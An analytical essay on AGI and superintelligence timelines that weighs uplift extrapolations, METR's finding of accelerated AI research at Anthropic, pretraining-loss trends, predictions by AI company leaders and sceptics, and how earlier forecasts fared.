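Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months and end in spring 2028.

Changing one number at a time shows how much each one matters:

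| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |

The requirement affects the forecast least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's figure, adds less than four months. The doubling time and the present uplift matter much more, and the estimates of both are based partly on self-reports from Anthropic's employees.

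In September 2025, the Anthropic staff who used its coding tool most reported a median uplift of 1.25x. A survey about seven months later, when staff were using Mythos Preview, found an average of 4x. The extra speed had therefore grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

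If staff overstated the extra speed by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time would not change. For example, if they reported twice the true figure both times, the true figure still grew twelvefold. But the surveys covered different groups and used different kinds of average, so some of the growth may come from those differences.

Several people have doubted the figure of 4 itself. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends questioning employees who understand exactly what "uplift" means, because others may count low-value work they would never have done without AI. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, thought a similar staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

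People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. In a METR (2025) trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it was making them faster. A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected a lot from AI were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest believable figure. The last row of the table shows that an uplift of 1.04 would delay the Automated Coder by about two years.

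### How the authors' dates have moved

Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their forecasts later when the AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025. Lifland had previously given 2030 as his median for a "superhuman coder," a slightly stronger system than the Automated Coder. His new median for the Automated Coder was early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again, moving Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. In August the dates came slightly closer. Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

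A much bigger change followed on November 10, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Every author now thinks that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. An AI that can replace a company's researchers can presumably replace its programmers too.

| Author | Automated Coder, as of August | Superhuman AI Researcher, as of November | TED-AI, as of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Slightly before mid-2028 | Probably 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |
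| Lifland | Slightly before mid-2030 | Probably 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Halstead | Before 2030 | Probably 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

The range in the last column covers all the authors. Their November update cites a toy model of the step to superintelligence by the researcher Tom Davidson. In that model, the step takes about a year if better software alone can keep the acceleration going.

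These forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The authors stated this assumption only in August, when they discovered that they had not all been assuming the same thing. The assumption makes their dates hard to compare with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members may have allowed for government action. But it suits the question of how much a ban would interrupt, because the forecasts describe what companies could build without one. It also means a long pause would not prove the forecasts wrong.

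TED-AI, a system that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task, would do more than the panel's definition of AGI requires, apart from the conditions about price and sale. It would also come close to the Future of Life Institute's definition of superintelligence, which differs only in requiring a significant margin. If the forecast is right, a ban on superintelligence passed in 2027 would apply to systems that companies were already training.

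### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main reason for the November change. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

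The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company has not released. METR estimates that the yearly rise in scores went from about 15 points to about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

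When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

A single jump can also make average progress look faster. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fitted quite well with a one-time leap when Anthropic built Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This would mean Anthropic has still sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that a jump alone could explain the progress of Anthropic's public models, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

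METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

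In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the work

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks its finding is more dramatic than it looks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that effective compute grows through both chips and software. AI assistants have not made Anthropic's chip supply grow faster, so all of the acceleration must come from software.

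Suppose chips and software each used to provide half a unit of progress per year. If chips still provide half a unit, doubling total progress to two units a year requires software to provide one and a half, three times as much as before. If software instead used to provide two-thirds of the progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast as before.

Research also needs experiments, which take computing. Cotra assumes that labor and computing are equally important, so that

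speed of software progress ∝ √(labor × experiment computing)

With computing unchanged, tripling the speed requires nine times as much labor. Cotra is unsure how much software really sped up, so she uses a range of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. She then raises the labor estimate to about 10 times, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar uplift of about 12.

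A tenfold uplift in this sense means a researcher does ten days' work in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would accomplish much less, because they would have to coordinate.

The answer depends heavily on the square root. If labor counted for two-thirds of research and computing for one-third, tripling the speed would take about 5 times as much labor instead of 9. If the shares were reversed, it would take 27 times as much. The match with employees' reports somewhat supports Cotra's assumption, but METR has previously distrusted the ways people at the same company reported uplift.

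If the speed-up keeps compounding, simple extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this "naive," and it holds only if nothing else becomes scarce as labor becomes plentiful.

### The methods behind the November dates

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI makes overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. A quick way to get about the same number is to credit AI with 80% of the extra speed:

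1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This was a bad result for their own model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress so much by November 2026. They therefore tried several other ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
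| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method runs the model many times with different assumptions and discards every run in which AI has not sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median predicted date in the remaining runs is February 2027. But only a few runs matched this speed-up, and they may have done so for the wrong reason. Also requiring the runs to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the predicted dates later.

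The other methods agree quite well, but they don't provide six independent pieces of evidence, because most rely on Anthropic's internal figures or METR's reading of them. If METR has overestimated how much of the acceleration comes from AI, several of the dates will be too early. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly, may have made some modeling errors, and could not determine why the model had failed.

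### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second set of measurements appeared on November 22, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. This loss measures how well a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) uses a version called perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

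In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed figures for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same code from the company. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

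OpenAI may have been catching up. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), the company had failed for two years to train successfully at a larger scale. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its training problems and then applied a backlog of human ideas on chips it already had, loss would drop quickly for a while without much help from AI. The next few models should help test this explanation, because the drop would slow once the backlog ran out.

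The measurement is also open to doubt, because the set of test code is small and OpenAI's models don't all split text into tokens in the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this is unlikely.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later model trained with much more reinforcement learning. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. If that index rises at the same rate as Epoch's, which was gaining 15 points a year, the 22-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

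The reverse may now be happening. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has broken its trend while Epoch's index and a similar one from METR have not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model could predict text much better than its predecessor and still gain less from extra reasoning. Until somebody settles this, the sevenfold figure is weak evidence that AGI is seven times closer, or even twice as close.

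Pachocki wants companies to use loss to set common limits, which they would not pass until they could monitor their models well enough. This might appeal to drafters of a ban, because better training methods weaken a limit on FLOP but would not weaken a limit on loss. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

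### What could slow things down

Every method above extends a trend beyond the data. The uplift forecast runs to 20, but the highest survey estimate available in August was 4. The full model predicts that growth will speed up near the end as AI learns to do the last few coding tasks. Growth could instead slow down if those tasks turn out to be much harder than the rest.

Epoch AI found that whether AI progress appears to accelerate can depend on the test used. It looked at four measures and saw faster progress in three of them from about the time companies introduced reasoning models. The fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML, rose in a straight line. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not trained them for. Gains from reinforcement learning may be largest on the kinds of work that companies choose to train models on.

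Data is another possible constraint. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves at the same pace as algorithms. Lifland guesses that modeling data properly would make his forecast dates a bit later, at least if AI-written training data can't fully replace human-written data.

The supply of chips could matter more. In Cotra's formula, a hundredfold increase in labor makes research ten times as fast even with no additional chips. This may overstate the speedup. If each important idea needs a large experiment, even a thousand brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Whitfill and colleagues lean toward this view in their research on time horizons, arguing that companies need more computing power to find better algorithms.

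METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but according to Mowshowitz, the company redacted that analysis too. The AI Futures Project now accounts for the time needed to train a new model with each improvement, which makes the fastest scenarios less likely. It leaves out the possibility that AI will also speed up chip design and manufacturing, which would make progress faster.

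The step from coding to all cognitive work is the hardest to justify. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks.

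Halstead cites some contrary evidence. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste. But those tasks also had checkable answers. He thinks it plausible that a lack of sound judgment and trustworthiness, rather than of technical skill, will hold back the Automated Coder.

AI could still get very good at AI research without good judgment in every field, since a company can test whether a new training method works. The feedback loop might then produce systems that learn the other skills quickly. The AI Futures Project expects this, which is why its forecasts put TED-AI so soon after the Superhuman AI Researcher. Someone who thinks that learning law or management takes years of real-world feedback has reason to forecast a longer gap.

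### A simpler model with a later date

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who has written about the limits of time horizon, built a simpler version of the AI Futures Model with eight parameters. According to *Notes*, it predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. With fewer parameters, a lucky guess is less likely to go unnoticed, and it is easier to see which assumption changes the date.

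Kwa published this forecast in February 2026, before Mythos and before METR's work at Anthropic. By July he argued that coding agents alone probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, because they were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. The productivity gain is much smaller than eightfold because AI tends to write longer code, and some of that code would not have been worth a person's time to write. A forecast made from today's figures might well give a date earlier than 2032.

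Even without any change, Kwa's date is about 25 years before the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's overall median for AGI. Kwa's date is for AI doing nearly all AI research, while the panel's is for a product on sale that can do every desk job. The first would not by itself produce the second, but anyone who accepts both dates has to explain why building such a product would take about 25 more years once AI does nearly all AI research.

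## What company leaders and prominent researchers predict

The heads of AI companies usually give only their conclusions, while forecasters who build models have to show their assumptions. But company heads have seen AI systems that nobody outside their companies has used.

### Dates from the companies

On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses the term for an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive work people can typically do. It doesn't have to match a great physicist or composer.

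Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, uses a more demanding definition of AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October he expected it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) attributes the forecast to an interview in the Wall Street Journal's magazine and adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

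Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human could pass, so a system that did would be closer to superintelligence than to Legg's Minimal AGI. The test would also be hard to run fairly, because far less text existed in 1911 and a model might fail only for lack of training data.

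The two forecasts are consistent, since Legg expects an easier milestone slightly sooner. But the two men work at the same company and see much the same evidence, so their agreement adds little support to either forecast. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the company set up an institute in September to debate what should follow AGI, on the premise that AGI is close.

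Dario Amodei of Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. A month later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was about 90% confident it would arrive within ten years and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three. He made these predictions before Mythos, so he may well expect it sooner now.

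Sam Altman's statements are harder to interpret. In September 2025 he said he would be very surprised if by 2030 no model could do things that people cannot, according to Fortune (2025). Early in 2026 he told Forbes that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI or come very close. AivoraAI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he didn't think anyone was "anywhere close," and that Altman then called his own claim spiritual rather than literal.

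Altman had earlier described AGI as basically built. In July he said it was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. By September, well under a year after the first claim, he was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term," though he also told customers he expected GPT-6 Astra to invent things in an "AGI-like" way.

Altman's latest remarks are about the singularity instead, a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control and understanding. On a podcast released on December 6, 2026, he said humanity was on the eve of it. Newsweek's Tom Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that there is no agreed way to measure it. Altman gave no date and said he couldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029.

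He is not very confident that companies could let AI improve itself without human help and without harming people, so he wants limits on how far and how fast this goes. In September he told Axios (2026) that he suspected safety work would determine OpenAI's pace from then on. If he is right, the public may have to wait for some systems that OpenAI already knows how to build.

### Greg Brockman and "the AGI era"

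OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He suggested people might look back in a few years and date AGI to "about this model."

Brockman particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, often faster than a person can. In OpenAI's demonstrations, it formatted a legal contract, laid out a circuit board and drafted a tax return. This is ordinary paid work, and the company's charter defines AGI in terms of such work. But the demonstrations don't show how often Astra makes serious mistakes in a real office, or how many other jobs it could do.

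He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing." When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term had contractual consequences under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, but Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term.

The coverage left out some of the hedging. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, explains that OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI. The headline of Constantin (2026) is blunter: *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

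Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, agreed that AGI had arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that researchers were less impressed. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not.

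Walsh and Brockman could both be right, because OpenAI's charter asks only about paid work.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to how OpenAI's charter defines AGI. She argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition leaves out qualities such as ethical judgment and care. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans," and she asks which humans, and at what. She doesn't accept that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to test it against, though by the same reasoning nobody could prove that it isn't.

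Brockman had also promoted Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, considered the result meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Walsh noted that the test covers only one part of intelligence and doubted that any single test could cover all of it.

### Predictions for 2027

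Some experts think even superintelligence could come "as soon as next year", according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published on November 19 by Defense One, a news site about the US military. They worry that AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. The AI Futures Project had updated its forecasts on similar grounds nine days earlier, so the experts' view may not be independent evidence. "As soon as next year" is also an earliest date, so someone who thought superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 could truthfully say it.

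The State of AI Report, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, predicts "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Brockman and Huang have already fulfilled the prediction if a company leader's announcement is enough. Under the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition, the predicted date is about 30 years earlier than the experts' overall median.

### Researchers who expect a longer wait

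Yann LeCun thinks companies won't reach human-level intelligence by making language models larger. He says these models lack a good "world model," an internal picture of how the world works that lets people and animals predict the results of their actions. In talks he has compared the text used to train a large model with what a four-year-old has seen:

text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

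sight: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes a second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The text used to train a large language model would take one person hundreds of thousands of years to read, but a small child has already taken in about as much data by seeing. LeCun concludes that text alone can't teach a machine most of what people know about the world. His company, AMI Labs, is developing systems that learn world models instead.

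Bytes are a crude measure of learning, though. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to reason. Developers train many current models on images as well as text. LeCun's argument is most convincing for robots and other physical work. It matters less for mathematics and software, which he treated as exceptions in Seoul.

Brockman takes the opposite view. In spring 2026 he told Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had "definitively" settled the debate over how far text models can go, and that these models would reach AGI. OpenAI had just dropped video generation to concentrate on text models. Hassabis, who lists several unsolved technical limits, seems to be somewhere between the two.

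Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, argues that neural networks are unreliable outside familiar territory and need to work alongside systems that handle explicit rules and facts. He has also made a bet that somebody can check. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. They include:

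- following the plot of a new film;
- learning almost any new video game within hours;
- writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description;
- turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

AI has made a lot of progress on several of these tasks in 2026. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games, is relevant to the second, and AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of new theorems. But three of the ten tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so AI has to manage at least one of those three. Marcus could therefore win even if AI had taken over most office work.

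Two other cautious forecasts date from late 2025. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AGI was about a decade away, partly because AI agents couldn't learn on the job or use computers well. In November, Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, said that AI that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. He thought existing models were much worse than people at applying what they had learned to new situations.

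Astra has since weakened both arguments. It is good at using computers, and its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests that it adapts to new problems much better than 2025 models did. Neither result shows that it could learn a job over several months as a new employee does, so both arguments still partly hold.

### What the speakers know and what they want

Company leaders know about their unreleased models, so they are better informed about the near future than most outsiders. In July, two months before Astra's release, Altman admitted that he was perhaps too confident about OpenAI's progress and its coming models. Knowledge of unreleased models helps in forecasting the next year or two, but a promising training run is much weaker evidence about 2035.

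Company leaders also benefit from predicting an early date. Investors will pay more for a company that is about to build AGI, and ambitious researchers will want to work there. Leaders may also be campaigning for or against regulation. Even without these motives, they would probably give early dates, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies.

Some of their statements seem to go against their interests but may also serve them. Altman's call for limits could slow his own company, for instance, but warning the public that a product may become too powerful to control also tells investors that it is powerful. The skeptics have interests too. LeCun's company needs investors to believe that language models aren't enough, and Marcus has spent years criticizing the methods that OpenAI is betting on.

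A ban could change what company leaders say. If it were a crime to build AI that exceeds human ability, an executive who boasted of superhuman models would be giving prosecutors evidence. Companies would have a reason to play down their progress when regulators most needed to know about it.

Incentives are a reason for caution, but they don't prove the dates wrong. Todd found that company leaders' recent forecasts had been only slightly too optimistic. A bigger problem for anyone using their predictions of AGI is that most can't be scored:

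| Speaker | What they expect | When | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, September 2026 | AGI | Now, in his personal view | None |
| Altman, December 2026 | The singularity | Soon, with no date | None |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | Over 50%, provisionally 65% |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Powerful AI | By early 2029, or by 2036 | About 50%, or about 90% |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None |
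| Sutskever, November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a human | 2030 to 2045 | None |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 | None |

Even a dated prediction is hard to grade if the event it describes is vague. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. Companies did use agents that year, so a more generous judge could have called it a hit.

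Legg's forecast is the easiest to score, provided that people can agree on whether Minimal AGI has arrived. Using squared error, where lower is better, his 65% would score

(1 − 0.65)² ≈ 0.12 if it arrives before 2028

(0 − 0.65)² ≈ 0.42 if it does not

A 50% forecast would score 0.25 whatever the outcome. Relative to that score, Legg loses slightly more if he is wrong than he gains if he is right, and the outcome will be known by January 2028. Altman's claim about the singularity can't be scored this way.

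## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Many forecasts on narrow questions about test scores, revenue and mathematics can now be checked against events, unlike forecasts of the singularity. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

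### Test scores and revenue

Todd also graded his own predictions, from an article he wrote in March 2025 and forecasts he gave the LEAP expert panel that August. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given. For the other two, progress was much faster than he predicted.

The worse of the two forecasts was about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most people were. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

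Revenue also beat expectations. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue (twelve times the latest month's sales) by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by December may be too high.

He blames part of his error on adding where he should have multiplied. After a test score rises from 2% to 4%, doubling it twice more would give 16%, whereas adding two points twice more would give 8%. He had also guessed that progress would slow halfway back to its pre-2024 trend, but it didn't.

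Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Workers used AI for 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters expected but still a small share.

The record 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, rose in less than three weeks to about the level that LEAP's forecasters expected at the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what it would be at the end of the year, and the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

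The same panelists were asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes

log₂(8 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings

That increase would take about five months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.5 months, or about ten at the older rate of one every seven months. METR measured those rates on the 50% horizon, so they may not apply exactly here. Even so, panelists who answered 2030 must have expected a sharp slowdown.

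Superforecasters were less cautious than the experts on that question, which is unusual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament. Language models scored higher than participants had expected on three tests, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. In 2026, adjusting every superforecaster's date to offset excessive caution would have overcorrected if the group had already learned from its mistakes.

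Not everyone was too slow, however. At the start of 2025 a website called AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly its own readers. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their results:

| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
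| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55%, or 72% after a new OpenAI model | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after the same model | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

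These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025. Todd, forecasting months later, expected a lower score even for 2026. But although the group was bullish, it predicted only about half the actual revenue. This was partly because its starting figure dated from August 2024, and revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by December. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, so their forecasts would still have been too low with the right starting figure.

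### Open problems in mathematics

The biggest misses were in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem until about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

The survey question's wording makes the forecast error slightly larger. In the 2023 version, Grace and colleagues counted solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. If the 2024 survey kept this wording and OpenAI needed less than a year for Navier–Stokes, the task was already feasible at some point after September 2025, less than 12 months before the proof and about 28 years before the median date.

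On October 6, OpenAI announced solutions to more than a hundred other problems. This matters because the question says "problems," in the plural, and one proof might have been a fluke. The mathematician Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts, for *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), that he had thought one of them, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction." Even before the announcement, Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) included a declaration in which 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI could solve major open problems in many fields.

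Researchers also misjudged the order in which AI would master tasks. In 2023 they expected AI to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems good enough for a top journal in 22, and solve a famous math problem in 27. AI has now done both of the math tasks, but robots still don't wire houses. If a definition of AGI requires AI to do every task, its date depends on whichever task takes longest, and the researchers evidently had trouble predicting which that would be.

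Other groups were less far out, or at least harder to convict. Spread evenly over 15 years, the 60% chance that LEAP's median expert gave a Millennium result by 2040 is 4% a year, or about 6% by the end of 2026. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. By squared error, where a coin toss scores 0.25, his forecast scores

(1 − 0.07)² ≈ 0.86

In mid-2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, based on 17 forecasters. The question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so it could stay open for some time.

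Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy." Schmidt deserves credit, though with enough people making bold predictions, someone was likely to be right about mathematics.

### How AI 2027 has fared

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote their forecast, *AI 2027*, as a story with dates and numbers. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its programming at the start of 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later because AGI could be delayed by decades and could hardly come much sooner.

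Two of its authors have since graded AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. If events take twice as long as in the story, the pace is 50%. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out. In the story, leading companies reach $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, so its pace was about a third of the story's.

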